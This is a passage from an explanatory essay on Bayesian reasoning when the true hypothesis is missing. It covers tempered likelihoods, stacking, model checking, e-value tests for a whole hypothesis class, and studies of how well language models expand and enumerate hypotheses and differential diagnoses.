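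The trend suggests that with infinitely many inputs it would never recover. Grünwald and van Ommen do not prove this for regression, but Grünwald and John Langford proved in 2007 that permanent failure is possible in a more artificial classification problem. When the noise really was equally strong everywhere, so that the truth was among the hypotheses, standard updating worked very well and extra inputs did no harm.

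This happens because a mixture of hypotheses can predict better than any one of them. When complicated curves all pass near (0, 0) but differ elsewhere, their combined prediction is precise at zero and vague everywhere else. This resembles the real pattern of noise, which no single hypothesis can represent. The posterior probability of each degree depends on how well its whole mixture of curves has predicted the data so far, so the higher degrees gain probability even though their individual curves are poor. The mixture has a good log score, but using its average curve to predict y gives large errors.

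### Weakening the likelihood

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to make each observation count for less by raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

P(h | data) ∝ P(data | h)^η × P(h)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results must still be rescaled to sum to one. Setting η to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 ignores the data. Statisticians call using η in this way tempering the likelihood. In the example with the 30% and 80% coins, an η of 0.4 would reduce the odds after 100 tosses from 800,000 to 1 to about 230 to 1.

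The right η depends on the unknown truth, so their method, SafeBayes, estimates it from the data. For each of many values of η, it goes through the data in order and averages the hypotheses' log losses on the next point, weighted by the current posterior. It then chooses the value with the lowest total. The hypotheses must be scored separately because their combined prediction can have a low loss even when the individual hypotheses predict badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen scored the combined prediction instead, the best-scoring η was close to 1 and the problem remained.

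SafeBayes set η to about 0.4 for the polynomial data and predicted well. In the main experiments, it did far better than standard updating when the model was wrong and slightly worse when the model was right. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the data to cause problems, and say that researchers still need to test whether real data cause similar failures.

Tempering cannot add a missing hypothesis, however. With η at 0.4, the odds for the 30% coin still reach 800,000 to 1, though this takes 250 tosses instead of 100.

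### Combining false models

The two false coin hypotheses can produce a correct prediction when combined. A weighted average with 60% of the weight on the 30% coin and 40% on the 80% coin gives a probability of heads of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5. Bayesian model averaging instead uses the posterior probabilities as weights. After 100 tosses, nearly all the weight is on the 30% coin, so the combined prediction is about 30%.

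Yao and colleagues recommend a method called stacking, which chooses weights according to how well the combination predicts. It leaves out one observation at a time, fits each model to the others and records the probability that the model gives to the one left out. It then finds the weights w that maximize

(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)

where y₋ᵢ is all the data except observation i. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) gives the method a Bayesian justification, showing that in M-complete problems the stacked prediction approaches the best Bayesian choice as the data grow.

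In one test, Yao and colleagues drew data from a bell curve centred on 3.4. The eight candidate models were bell curves of the same width, centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. The curve at 3 is closest to the true one. With 100 observations, model averaging would typically favour it over the curve at 4 by about 20,000 to 1. Stacking combined several models and predicted new data better, except when the sample was very small. It could not match the true curve exactly, because mixing bell curves with different centres produces a wider distribution.

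Stacking also handled repeated hypotheses better. As Yao and colleagues kept adding copies of the curve at 4 to the list, model averaging gave that curve more weight and its predictions got worse. Stacking's predictions stayed the same apart from small numerical fluctuations.

Stacking weights can be unstable in small samples, and a 60% weight on the 30% hypothesis does not mean that hypothesis has a 60% chance of being true. If the coin landed heads 90% of the time, no weighted average of the two hypotheses could put the chance of heads above 80%. Yao and colleagues would prefer to build a larger model that contains the separate ones, but they note that this can take a lot of thought and computation.

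### What guarantees are possible

Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, ask how well a learner can do when the truth may lie outside its hypothesis space. They measure regret, the average amount by which the learner's log loss exceeds that of the best hypothesis in the space. They then look for the method with the smallest worst-case regret. That smallest value is called the minimax regret.

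They find that minimax regret depends mainly on the size and complexity of the hypothesis space, and much less on how many other processes could have generated the data. In one calculation, the hypotheses were coins that land heads between 25% and 75% of the time, but the real coin could have any chance of heads. With a sample size of 1,000, the minimax regret for predicting the next toss was only about 0.2% higher than if the real coin's chance of heads were certain to be in that range.

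The method that achieves this may mix in distributions from outside the hypothesis space. Vituri and Feder also study learners that can only mix their own hypotheses, as ordinary Bayesian updating does. For the same coins, this restriction adds about 0.3 bits to the minimax regret over a sequence of tosses, compared with the case where the truth is always in the range. The added regret does not grow with the number of tosses.

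These results don't guarantee good predictions, because regret leaves out the gap between the best hypothesis and the truth. Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time. The best hypothesis in the range is 75%, and its predictions lose about 0.10 bits more per toss than the true probability would. Over 1,000 tosses, the extra loss is about 105 bits, hundreds of times more than the 0.3 bits.

Regret can even be negative, meaning that the mixture has a better log score than the best single hypothesis. This happens in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression and also in an example from Vituri and Feder, where a process nearly always repeats its last result, so a sequence is almost all heads or almost all tails. The best single coin hypothesis is a fair coin, which predicts such sequences very badly, while a mixture of coins soon adapts to whichever result keeps appearing.

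### Whether language models learn from a prompt in a Bayesian way

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. In 2022, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues interpreted it as Bayesian inference about which task the prompt comes from. On this view, training on a huge amount of text gives the model something like a prior over tasks, and the examples in the prompt update it:

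p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | prompt, task) × p(task | prompt)

The model does not need to store a list of tasks or carry out this sum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes in-context learning as "amortized" inference, in which training finds a rule that approximates the answers Bayes' rule would give, and the model reuses that rule for each prompt. The rule also reflects any assumptions in the mixture of training tasks.

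Some good evidence supports this interpretation. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reviews work in which simplified Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, came close to the best possible Bayesian predictions on linear tasks. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave language models sequences of flips from biased coins. The models often started with poor priors but then updated their predictions broadly as Bayes' rule requires. The flips also affected their predictions more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias did.

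Falck, Wang and Holmes tested a stricter condition, the martingale property, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). When the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian's current prediction must equal the average prediction they expect to make after seeing one more example. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 60%, and would move to 70% after a head and 50% after a tail. The average is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50%, or 62%, not 60%, so the model violates the property. Falck and colleagues found violations in language models and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

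Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the departures they saw to bad priors. Bad priors cannot explain violations of the martingale property, because a Bayesian satisfies it with any prior. The two results are compatible if models follow Bayes' rule roughly but not exactly. Both studies used models much older than today's.

If the Bayesian interpretation is right, the training tasks act as a hypothesis space, and Berk's theorem suggests that a model given an unfamiliar task will settle on the closest familiar one. For example, a small model trained only on sequences from the 30% coin and the 80% coin, then given 100 tosses of a fair coin, half of them heads, would predict heads with a probability of about 30%. More tosses of the fair coin would bring its prediction even closer to 30%.

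Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, found signs of this in small language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models received numbered positions labelled 0 or 1. Under a threshold rule, every position from some point onward has the label 1. Under an interval rule, the labels return to 0 after a second point. When labels contradicted a threshold rule, the models' predictions changed, but as one would expect from a learner still trying to explain the contradictions with threshold rules.

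Ma and Wang (2025) prove in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* that a Transformer trained on tasks of varied difficulty can learn at the best possible rate even if the test tasks have a somewhat different distribution. They limit the difference using chi-squared divergence, which is infinite if the test includes tasks that had zero probability in training. The guarantee therefore covers familiar tasks that become more or less common, but not tasks that training could never have produced.

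Training on more varied tasks does not always help either. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified model that learns linear regression from its prompt. More varied training tasks could improve or worsen the model's performance, depending on how well they matched the test tasks.

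If in-context learning is not Bayesian, Berk's theorem gives no reason to expect the model to settle on the closest familiar task. It might combine familiar tasks into something better, much as stacking does, or it might fail to reach even the closest one. Researchers can find out by testing a model on tasks they kept out of its training. This is straightforward for a small Transformer whose training tasks they chose, but much harder for a large language model, because nobody has a complete list of the tasks in its training text.

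## Deciding when to look for new hypotheses

Bayesian updating cannot reveal that every hypothesis on a list is bad. A reasoner has to check separately whether the hypotheses fit the data. For example, a coin with a 30% chance of heads would hardly ever land heads 50 times in 100 flips, so that hypothesis fits such a result poorly. Statisticians call this model checking, and they have argued for decades about whether it belongs in Bayesian reasoning.

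### Checking a model against its own simulations

The statistician George Box thought that scientists alternate between estimation, in which they assume a model and work out its unknown quantities, and criticism, in which they ask whether the data discredit the model. Box (1982), in *Ecumenism in Statistics*, held that Bayes' rule completely solves estimation. He thought it could also help with criticism by comparing models, but that it could not do the most essential part of criticism because its answers are always conditional on the models it starts with. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, concluded that people should use a posterior only after checks have failed to discredit the model.

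*Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (Box, 1980) splits a model into a posterior, used for estimation, and a predictive part, used for criticism. The predictive part is the probability that the model as a whole gives to the data. Bayes' rule uses this number only as a denominator, which was 0.0055 in the original calculation for the doctor's rash. A low value alone does not discredit a model, so the critic has to check whether the data are unusual compared with what the model normally produces.

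Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, defend a way to do this by simulation:

1. Fit the model to the data, which gives a posterior over its unknown quantities.
2. Draw values from that posterior and use them to simulate a new data set of the same size. Repeat this many times.
3. See whether the real data would look out of place among the simulated ones, either by plotting them or by calculating some number T for each data set.

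If large values of T indicate a poor fit, the share of simulated data sets with a larger T than the real one is a p-value:

p = P(T(simulated data) > T(real data) | real data)

A very small p means that the fitted model would hardly ever produce data like these.

The result depends on which statistic T is checked. Suppose someone thinks a coin could have any fixed chance of heads, and 100 tosses give 50 heads but switch between heads and tails only 30 times. The number of heads fits the model, which also produces about 50. But independent tosses of such a coin would switch about 50 times, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 simulated sequences would have as few as 30 switches. Each toss seems to depend on the one before, and no fixed chance of heads can represent that.

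In one of Gelman's projects, the researchers began with a model of American elections that gave income the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the survey data against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong. They let the effect vary by state and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, the larger model also failed a check, and they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

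A check of this kind can reject a model even when nobody has a better one. Gelman and Shalizi compare this to physics at the start of the twentieth century. Mercury's orbit, the photoelectric effect and several other anomalies showed that Newtonian physics needed to change, before relativity and quantum mechanics existed to replace it.

Gelman and Shalizi think that every model in social science is false and that enough data would reject any of them, so they check a model to learn how it fails and whether the failure affects the conclusions they care about. Passing a check is good evidence that a model lacks a particular error only if the check would probably have caught that error.

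### The Bayesian objection

A strict Bayesian rejects such checks because they test a hypothesis space without specifying an alternative. The statistician Mark Schervish argued in 1995 that a hypothesis space should contain every probability distribution a person is willing to entertain. If they are willing to entertain another, they should add it and update as usual. Otherwise, they cannot reject the whole space without giving up on probability models altogether.

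Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can write down such a space. However many models they try, there are always others they had not thought of and could not dismiss in advance. This is a strong reply, because Schervish advises people to include the hypotheses they are willing to consider, and the doctor never thought of the disease.

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, makes a more practical objection. Kruschke agrees that checks are needed to escape an initial set of models, but thinks a p-value without an alternative is ambiguous. In one example, a straight line is fitted to 50 points that seem to curve upward. The check measures the curve with a statistic T, which is the sum of the two end points' heights above the line minus the sum of the two middle points' heights. About 11.6% of simulated data sets have a larger T than the real one, so the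 check does not reject the line. But when Kruschke adds a squared term and allows for outliers, the estimated curvature is 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26. Kruschke had generated the points from such a curve, so the check missed a real error.

Analysts can also keep trying new versions of T until they get the result they want. Kruschke therefore recommends using a check to notice a pattern, then building a larger model that includes it and estimating the pattern's size by Bayes' rule. This is good advice once somebody has seen the curve, but a check still has to find the misfit first, and a T that uses only four of the 50 points is weak.

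In their *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’* (2013), Gelman and Shalizi admit they have no general rule for how large a misfit must be before it matters. They also imagine an artificial intelligence doing Bayesian data analysis. It could fit models easily, and might even expand them by combining existing pieces, but they are puzzled about how it would check its models without a "homunculus", a little person inside it who looks at the graphs.

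### Testing a whole class of hypotheses

One way to automate a check is to set up a competition. On one side is the entire class of hypotheses, represented by whichever member fits the data best. On the other is a flexible predictor that belongs to no hypothesis in the class and simply learns from the data as they arrive. If q is the probability that the flexible predictor gives each observation before seeing it, the test calculates

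E = Π q(yₛ | earlier data) / max over h of Π p_h(yₛ)

The symbol Π means the product of the probabilities of all the observations. The test rejects the class when E reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm (rejecting a class that contains the truth). For a 5% chance, E must reach 20.

Consider the fair coin and the two false hypotheses again, that it lands heads 30% or 80% of the time. The flexible predictor could give heads a probability of (heads so far + ½) / (tosses so far + 1). If half the tosses land heads, the results are:

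| Tosses | Posterior probability of the 30% hypothesis | E, the evidence against both hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 0.6 |
| 20 | 94% | 1.0 |
| 50 | 99.9% | 9 |
| 100 | 99.9999% | 490 |

The posterior probability of the 30% hypothesis rises along with the evidence against the class. When E passes 20, just after the 60th toss, updating has already made that hypothesis almost certain.

The limit on false alarms has a short proof. Suppose some hypothesis h in the class is true, and compare the flexible predictor with h alone. Each observation y multiplies their ratio by q(y) / p_h(y). Since y occurs with probability p_h(y), the average multiplier is

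Σ p_h(y) × q(y) / p_h(y) = Σ q(y) = 1

The ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays a fair game. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The best-fitting member of the class fits at least as well as h, so E never exceeds the ratio.

The limit holds even if the analyst checks E after every observation and stops as soon as it is high enough. This isn't true of an ordinary p-value, because the more often the analyst checks it, the more likely it is to be low at least once by chance.

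The flexible predictor partly solves the problem of the catch-all's unknown likelihood by giving every observation a definite probability without requiring a list of the missing hypotheses. That probability does not estimate the catch-all's true likelihood, and it doesn't need to. A poor predictor cannot raise the chance of a false alarm above α, but it may never outperform a false class.

Li and colleagues show that, for a predictor that counts labels, the logarithm of E grows in the long run at a rate equal to the smallest KL divergence between the truth and any member of the class. This is the divergence of the hypothesis that updating settles on under Berk's theorem, so the test detects the gap that remains after updating. For the coin, the rate is 0.087 per toss, which gives 8.7 after 100 tosses, minus about 2.5 lost while the predictor learns. If the class is wrong only about cases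 that never come up, the rate is zero and the test cannot detect the error.

### Surprise is not evidence against the class

Li and colleagues show why a single surprising observation is a poor signal that a learner should look for new hypotheses. They measure surprise as −log p, where p is the probability the learner gave to what it observed.

Suppose the only hypothesis is that a coin lands heads 99% of the time, and the first 50 tosses are all heads. A tail on the next toss would be very surprising but would leave E almost unchanged, because the flexible predictor, like the hypothesis, gives it a probability of about 1%. If another tail follows, E nearly triples, because the predictor now gives a tail a probability of about 2.9%. The fifth tail in a row takes E past 20.

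Smaller deviations can also add up. No single toss of the fair coin was surprising under the 30% hypothesis, but 100 tosses together were enough to reject it. A rule triggered by single surprising observations would tend to respond to the lone tail and miss deviations that build up slowly.

### Repairing a theory or replacing it

A failed check does not show what to change. A prediction usually depends on both a central theory and auxiliary hypotheses, the further assumptions that connect the theory to an observation. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus did not move as Newton's theory seemed to require, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and calculated in 1845 that an unseen planet could explain the difference. Astronomers found the planet, Neptune, a year later. Le Verrier then explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit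 with another unseen planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the anomaly was resolved only when general relativity replaced Newton's theory.

Gershman uses a formula from Michael Strevens for how blame should be shared. Let h be the central theory and a the auxiliary hypothesis. If the observation rules out their combination and does nothing else, then

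P(h | observation) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

Suppose an astronomer is 90% sure of Newton's theory and, independently, 50% sure that there are no more planets. The anomaly lowers the probability of Newton's theory only to 82%, while the probability that there are no more planets falls to 9%. If the astronomer had been 90% sure that there were no more planets, the probability of Newton's theory would have fallen to 47%.

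Protecting a well-supported theory with a local repair can therefore be rational, and it led to the discovery of Neptune. But the same reasoning supported proposing Vulcan, a planet that does not exist, to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. The formula also assumes that some other combination of the theory and its auxiliaries explains the anomaly perfectly, which was false in Mercury's case.

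### When a wider search is worth its cost

Li and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the evidence for a missing hypothesis from the decision to look for one. It uses their task with threshold and interval rules, on 16 numbered positions. The learner predicts the labels and starts with only the threshold rules, under which labels change from 0 to 1 at some point. Four kinds of process can make those rules fail:

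| Cause of the failures | What happens | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A threshold rule is right, but 8% of observed labels are flipped at random | 40% |
| Exceptions | One or two positions always break the threshold rule | 20% |
| Drift | The threshold moves partway through | 15% |
| Missing structure | The labels follow an interval rule, returning to 0 after a second point | 25% |

The same 8% of random flips occur in all four. The learner can carry on as before, wait for another label, patch a position by tracking its labels separately, or take a larger penalty to expand to a predictor that also considers interval rules. Its total score is the sum of its log scores minus its penalties.

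In one history, a threshold at position 4 explains every label except two, both at position 15. An interval rule has a probability of 71%, and a threshold with an exception has a probability of 21%. The two rules predict different labels for position 16, which nobody has observed, because an interval ending at 14 gives it the label 0 and an exception at 15 leaves it at 1.

Suppose the evidence so far is fixed, expansion carries a penalty of 4, and 30 predictions are left. If the next question is about position 16, the best choice is to wait, because the answer will help separate the two explanations. If it is about position 2, where the explanations agree, waiting gains nothing and the learner should expand immediately. With position 16 next and the same evidence, raising the penalty from 0.5 to 16 changes the best choice from expanding to waiting and then to patching.

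Li and colleagues give a simple version of the calculation. Let p be the probability that the learner needs the richer rules, and H the number of predictions left. Not expanding when it should costs Δ per prediction, and expanding when it shouldn't costs δ per prediction. If expansion has a price of c, it is better than never expanding when

H × [pΔ − (1 − p)δ] > c

For example, suppose Δ is 0.4, δ is 0.05 and c is 4. With 40 predictions left, the learner should expand if p is above 33%. With 20 left, p must be above 56%. With 10 left, expansion cannot produce a net gain even if the learner is certain it needs the richer rules.

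The location of the failures also helps with the choice between repair and expansion. A patch covers one position, while a rule also predicts positions nobody has observed. If two failures are next to each other, two patches do almost everything that an interval rule would. If they are at opposite ends of a group of five positions, the rule also covers the three in between. Li and colleagues found that, with the same number of failures, this wider spacing raised the highest extra cost at which expanding was still worthwhile over patching from 0.14 to 0.68 per remaining prediction.

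A fixed level of evidence is therefore a poor trigger for expansion. A program that expanded whenever a test like E passed one fixed level scored 1.19 nats per sequence worse than a near-optimal policy (a nat is the unit of log score when using natural logarithms). With a level tuned separately for each combination of penalties and length, it still scored 0.42 nats worse. Small Transformers trained on the task scored only 0.04 to 0.09 nats worse, including one trained on its score alone, without the correct decisions.

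### Language models that react to failures but do not act on them

Li and colleagues then tested language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave each model the observations, the prices, the number of rounds left and the next question. They read the probabilities the model gave to the four actions, and separately had it predict labels from the same history.

In every model, the predictions had shifted in response to the failures, moving toward the interval rule's labels in 53% to 65% of the cases where expanding was best. But 10 of the 13 model versions never chose to expand in those cases, and the other three did so at rates unrelated to their predictions. In the OLMo 3 Instruct models, the probability of expanding differed by at most one percentage point across the four kinds of process.

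The models still seemed to rely on threshold rules, because the shift also spread to positions that an interval rule would leave unchanged.

The researchers next gave the models more help. Listing the failures and where they repeated made no difference. Stating how much the learner could expect to gain per round from expanding made every model more likely to expand, but 11 of them responded to that number almost regardless of the price and the rounds left.

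Reasoning before answering fixed part of this problem. Three models that could reason at length weighed the stated gain against the price and the time left in roughly the right proportions. Their sensitivity to price was 1.12, 0.99 and 0.85, where 1 is correct. When the models had to work out the gain from the observations, only Qwen 3 8B finished reasoning within the limit. Even with reasoning, it made little use of the evidence, giving expansion at most 6 percentage points more when the labels followed an interval rule than in a matching threshold case.

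The task has only 16 positions, two labels and one richer family of rules. It also tells the learner what it would give up by searching and how much time is left, both of which a real investigator would have to estimate. A model with 32 billion parameters also failed to use the history to tell the four processes apart, though it weighed a stated gain somewhat better when it answered without reasoning. All these models are far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so the results do not show how the leading models would behave.

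### When every candidate makes the same mistake

The learner in that experiment could not choose what to observe next. Scientists can, and they often choose an experiment for which their current hypotheses predict different results. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* that this can fail when all the hypotheses leave out the same mechanism, because they may then agree with one another and all be wrong.

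They prove it for a simple case, which a medical example illustrates. Suppose researchers don't know how much a drug changes heart rate, and every model they consider assumes that it has no effect on temperature. According to those models, only heart-rate measurements can reveal anything about the unknown quantity. A program that always picks the most informative experiment will therefore measure heart rate forever, with increasing precision, and will never detect a rise in temperature if the drug causes one.

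Ma and colleagues trained a program to propose a change to the current class of models, together with an experiment to test whether the change is necessary. The program looks for experiments whose combined results no single setting of the current model's parameters could explain, because a flexible model can often fit each experiment separately by adjusting its parameters. In one of their calculations, neither of two experiments alone provides any evidence against the class, but an equal mixture of both provides the most.

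The program changes its class of hypotheses only after a test like E rejects it. Each new class needs another test, so the error allowance shrinks each time to keep the total from exceeding α. The jth class gets α / [j(j + 1)]. With α at 5%, the first class gets 2.5%, and the test rejects it if its ratio reaches 40. The second gets about 0.8%, and its ratio must reach 120. In simulations where the first class was adequate, the test wrongly rejected it 2.1% of the time.

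The main test used 400 simulated systems whose initial models lacked some mechanism, such as a response that levels off or a dependence on past states. With up to 32 experiments each, the results were:

| Method | Correct mechanism recovered |
|---|---|
| Choose changes and experiments together | 89.5% |
| Use the same class test, but choose them independently | 79.5% |
| Start with a much larger library of models | 77% |
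| Revise when prediction errors are large | 62% |
| Choose experiments on which the candidates disagree | 58% |

Starting with a larger library required fitting 422 candidate models per system, compared with 46 for the joint method, and still gave worse results. Revising in response to large errors also caused more false alarms, changing an adequate class 6.8% of the time, compared with 1.9% for the joint method.

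A harder test used 200 systems whose true mechanism was outside the library of possible changes. One example was hysteresis, in which a system's response depends on the path it took to its present state. The program rejected the current class in 92.5% of cases. It correctly reported that its library was insufficient in 88% and wrongly endorsed a model from the library in 5.5%. The method that chose changes and experiments independently did worse on these two measures, with 70% and 14%.

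This is good evidence that a program can detect when none of its available explanations works without rejecting many adequate ones. But the main tests used simulated systems that the program could experiment on repeatedly, after training on 2,000 similar ones. The program also needs a library that someone has written, and when that library is insufficient, it can report the problem but cannot invent the missing mechanism.

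### Asking a language model for new hypotheses

Murphy's Model Discovery Agent uses a language model to propose new hypotheses. The program starts with a pool of candidate formulas, updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses experiments. It also runs a predictive check, which measures how well the current best formula predicts a new result, fits all the data so far, or both. It prompts the language model for new formulas only if the error is too large.

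The request contains the observations, the scientific background and, if available, the current formulas and a description of where they fail. Without using the language model, the program then calculates how well each proposal explains the data, rescales the probabilities and keeps the best few. The language model can modify earlier proposals over several rounds, so it does not have to find the right formula at once.

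This arrangement partly answers Gelman and Shalizi's question about the homunculus by replacing the person who looks at the graphs with a measured error. However, the limit on that error is fixed in advance, so it does not depend on how much a better formula would be worth. The program also chooses experiments on which its candidate formulas disagree, so it can miss the shared mistakes that Ma and colleagues describe.

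The language model may also propose the wrong formula after a check fails. In one simulated reaction, the rate rose as a power of the concentration of the starting material. In the agent's best formula after 15 experiments, the rate leveled off at high concentrations, and the error was 0.115, more than twice the benchmark's limit of 0.05. A competing program, LLM-AutoSciLab, found a formula close to the true power law, with an error of 0.018.

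## How completely language models list the possible explanations

Murphy's program can choose a formula only if the language model proposes it. A proposal is valid if it fits the data, but a list of valid proposals can still leave out most of the explanations that fit. A list's coverage is the share of fitting explanations it contains. Both explanations on the doctor's list, a drug reaction and a viral infection, are valid because either can cause the rash, but the list's coverage is poor.

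Measuring what share of the possible explanations a model lists usually requires knowing all of them, and researchers seldom do. *HypoSpace* avoids this difficulty by using small problems for which a program can list every valid answer.

### Coverage when every answer is known

The benchmark has three kinds of problem. In the first, a model learns what disturbing parts of a system changes, and proposes diagrams of what causes what. For example, if disturbing A changes B and C, A might affect C directly or only through B. In the second, the model sees blocks from above and works out how they are stacked. In the third, it proposes logical rules that link two parents' traits to their offspring's.

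In the block problem, the view from above shows which squares hold blocks but not how high the stacks are. Blocks cannot float. If three squares hold blocks and each stack can be one, two or three blocks high, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 valid structures, and the model gets 27 attempts to find them. Suppose 24 of its proposals fit the view, but only 18 of those are different. The other three, also all different, wrongly put a block on an empty square. The model's scores would be:

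- **Validity**, the share of proposals that fit the observations: 24 / 27, or 89%
- **Uniqueness**, the share of proposals that do not repeat an earlier one: 21 / 27, or 78%
- **Recovery**, the share of all valid structures that the model found: 18 / 27, or 67%

The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, and included each model's earlier proposals in the prompt. When there were 27 valid structures, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 each recovered at least 95% of them. DeepSeek-R1 recovered 85%, Claude Opus 4 49%, GPT-4o 14% and Llama 3.3 6%. The table shows how the three strongest models' recovery fell on harder problems.

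| Model | Blocks: 27 valid structures, then 125 | Causal diagrams: six-part systems, then 160 valid diagrams | Genetic rules: easiest level, then hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99% → 75% | 99% → 71% | 100% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% → 65% | 99% → 72% | 100% → 47% |
| Grok 4 | 100% → 79% | 100% → 58% | 89% → 37% |

In the larger block and causal problems, every proposal from these three models was valid, so they missed answers only because they repeated earlier proposals. On the hardest genetic problems, they also made many invalid proposals. All seven models favoured simple rules on those problems, and none found any of the valid rules with four or five logical operations.

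Models also stopped too early. In one genetic problem with 40 valid rules, GPT-4o listed 9 and described the list as exhaustive. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 stopped at 23 and 22, which they treated as enough. A model's statement that its list is complete is therefore weak evidence of completeness.

Language models can be thorough when there are few possible explanations. On a problem based on real experiments with six yeast genes, GPT-5 and Grok 4 found every hypothesis that fit the data.

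### Why more answers may add few new ideas

One way to get more hypotheses is to send a model the same request many times. If it gives hypothesis h with probability p(h) each time, the expected number of different valid hypotheses after N answers is

Σ [1 − (1 − p(h))ᴺ]

where the sum covers all the valid hypotheses. Suppose a model always gives one of the 27 valid block structures. If they are all equally likely, 27 answers will contain about 17 different structures. But if two structures have 98% of the probability and the other 25 share the rest equally, 27 answers will contain only two or three, and even 512 answers will contain only about ten. Validity is 100% in both cases.

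A Good-Turing estimate would not reveal the problem, because it estimates the chance that the model's next answer will be new, not the share of valid structures the model has yet to list. In the second case, the estimate would be about 2% after 27 answers. This correctly implies that the next answer will probably be a repeat, but most of the valid structures are still missing.

Newer models also repeat themselves this way. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol problems with several correct solutions and collected 512 separate answers to each. The Python problems had an average of 222 to 355 known solutions, depending on difficulty, but the answers contained an average of one to four different solutions. The meal-planning problems had about 16 or 17 known solutions, and the answers contained five to seven.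 The model was solving puzzles rather than explaining data, and it could not see its earlier answers.

d'Aliberti and colleagues trace much of this repetition to a common kind of training that rewards a model whenever a program confirms that its answer is correct. All correct answers earn the same reward. If one of them starts out slightly more likely, the model produces it more often, so training reinforces it more often and makes it more likely still. In a small model, this training reduced the variety of correct answers in 14 of 15 comparisons. Storing one example of each correct solution and training on all of them equally improved both variety and accuracy.

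### Lists of possible diagnoses

A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 published cases that revealed information in stages. The models did best at naming the final diagnosis, which they got right more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham's press release on the study, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*. They did worst on the differential diagnosis, where their failure rates often exceeded 80%.

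Rao and colleagues counted an answer as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. Their failure rate therefore combines missed diagnoses with wrongly added ones, and it does not show how many failures came from a missed diagnosis.

A model with a high failure rate can also produce fairly good lists. If a question had ten options and a model judged each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would fail the question 80% of the time. The study's average accuracy, a separate measure, was only about 21 percentage points lower for differential diagnoses than for final diagnoses. The gap would have been far larger if partly correct lists had scored zero, so many of the failed lists were probably mostly right. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, which may have lowered the scores.

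Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, gave four models 302 difficult cases and had each model write five lists of up to seven diagnoses per case. Together, a model's five lists contained only about 30% to 35% of the diagnoses that physicians had listed. Some of this gap may be due to the scoring, which gave no credit for a plausible diagnosis that the physicians had left out, or for one that matched a different entry in a medical dictionary than the physicians' diagnosis did.

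In *EarlyDx* (2026), which used emergency hospital records, extra diagnoses were a bigger problem than missed ones. Claude Opus 4.8 found 83% of the recorded diagnoses that the evidence supported, but only 17% of the diagnoses it listed were on record. An experienced clinician working from the same records found 68%, and 20% of the clinician's list was on record. The hospital recorded only the diagnoses it finally billed for, so a reasonable possibility that doctors later ruled out counted as an error. A model can therefore find most of the final diagnoses and still omit many possibilities that a physician would want to check.

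### Ways to get a fuller list

The simplest remedy is to ask for alternatives, but this can reduce coverage. When Le Bronnec and Yokota showed models their earlier diagnoses and asked for a substantively different list, five lists produced this way covered less than five independent ones in 7 of 8 settings. Coverage fell by an average of about 8% of its original level. The same approach improved searches for evidence in all 8 settings, so its value depends on the task.

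Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often, increased coverage more reliably. It did so in 38 of 40 comparisons across five tasks, although the average quality of single answers fell in 25 of them. In *HypoSpace*, however, neither changing the temperature nor tripling the number of attempts consistently improved recovery on the hardest genetic problems.

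*HypoSpace* also tested asking models for hypotheses of a specified complexity. This improved recovery for four of the seven models, and Grok 4 went from finding none of the complex genetic rules to finding 17%. But the researchers used the known answers to decide how many hypotheses to request at each level of complexity, which nobody could do for a real problem.

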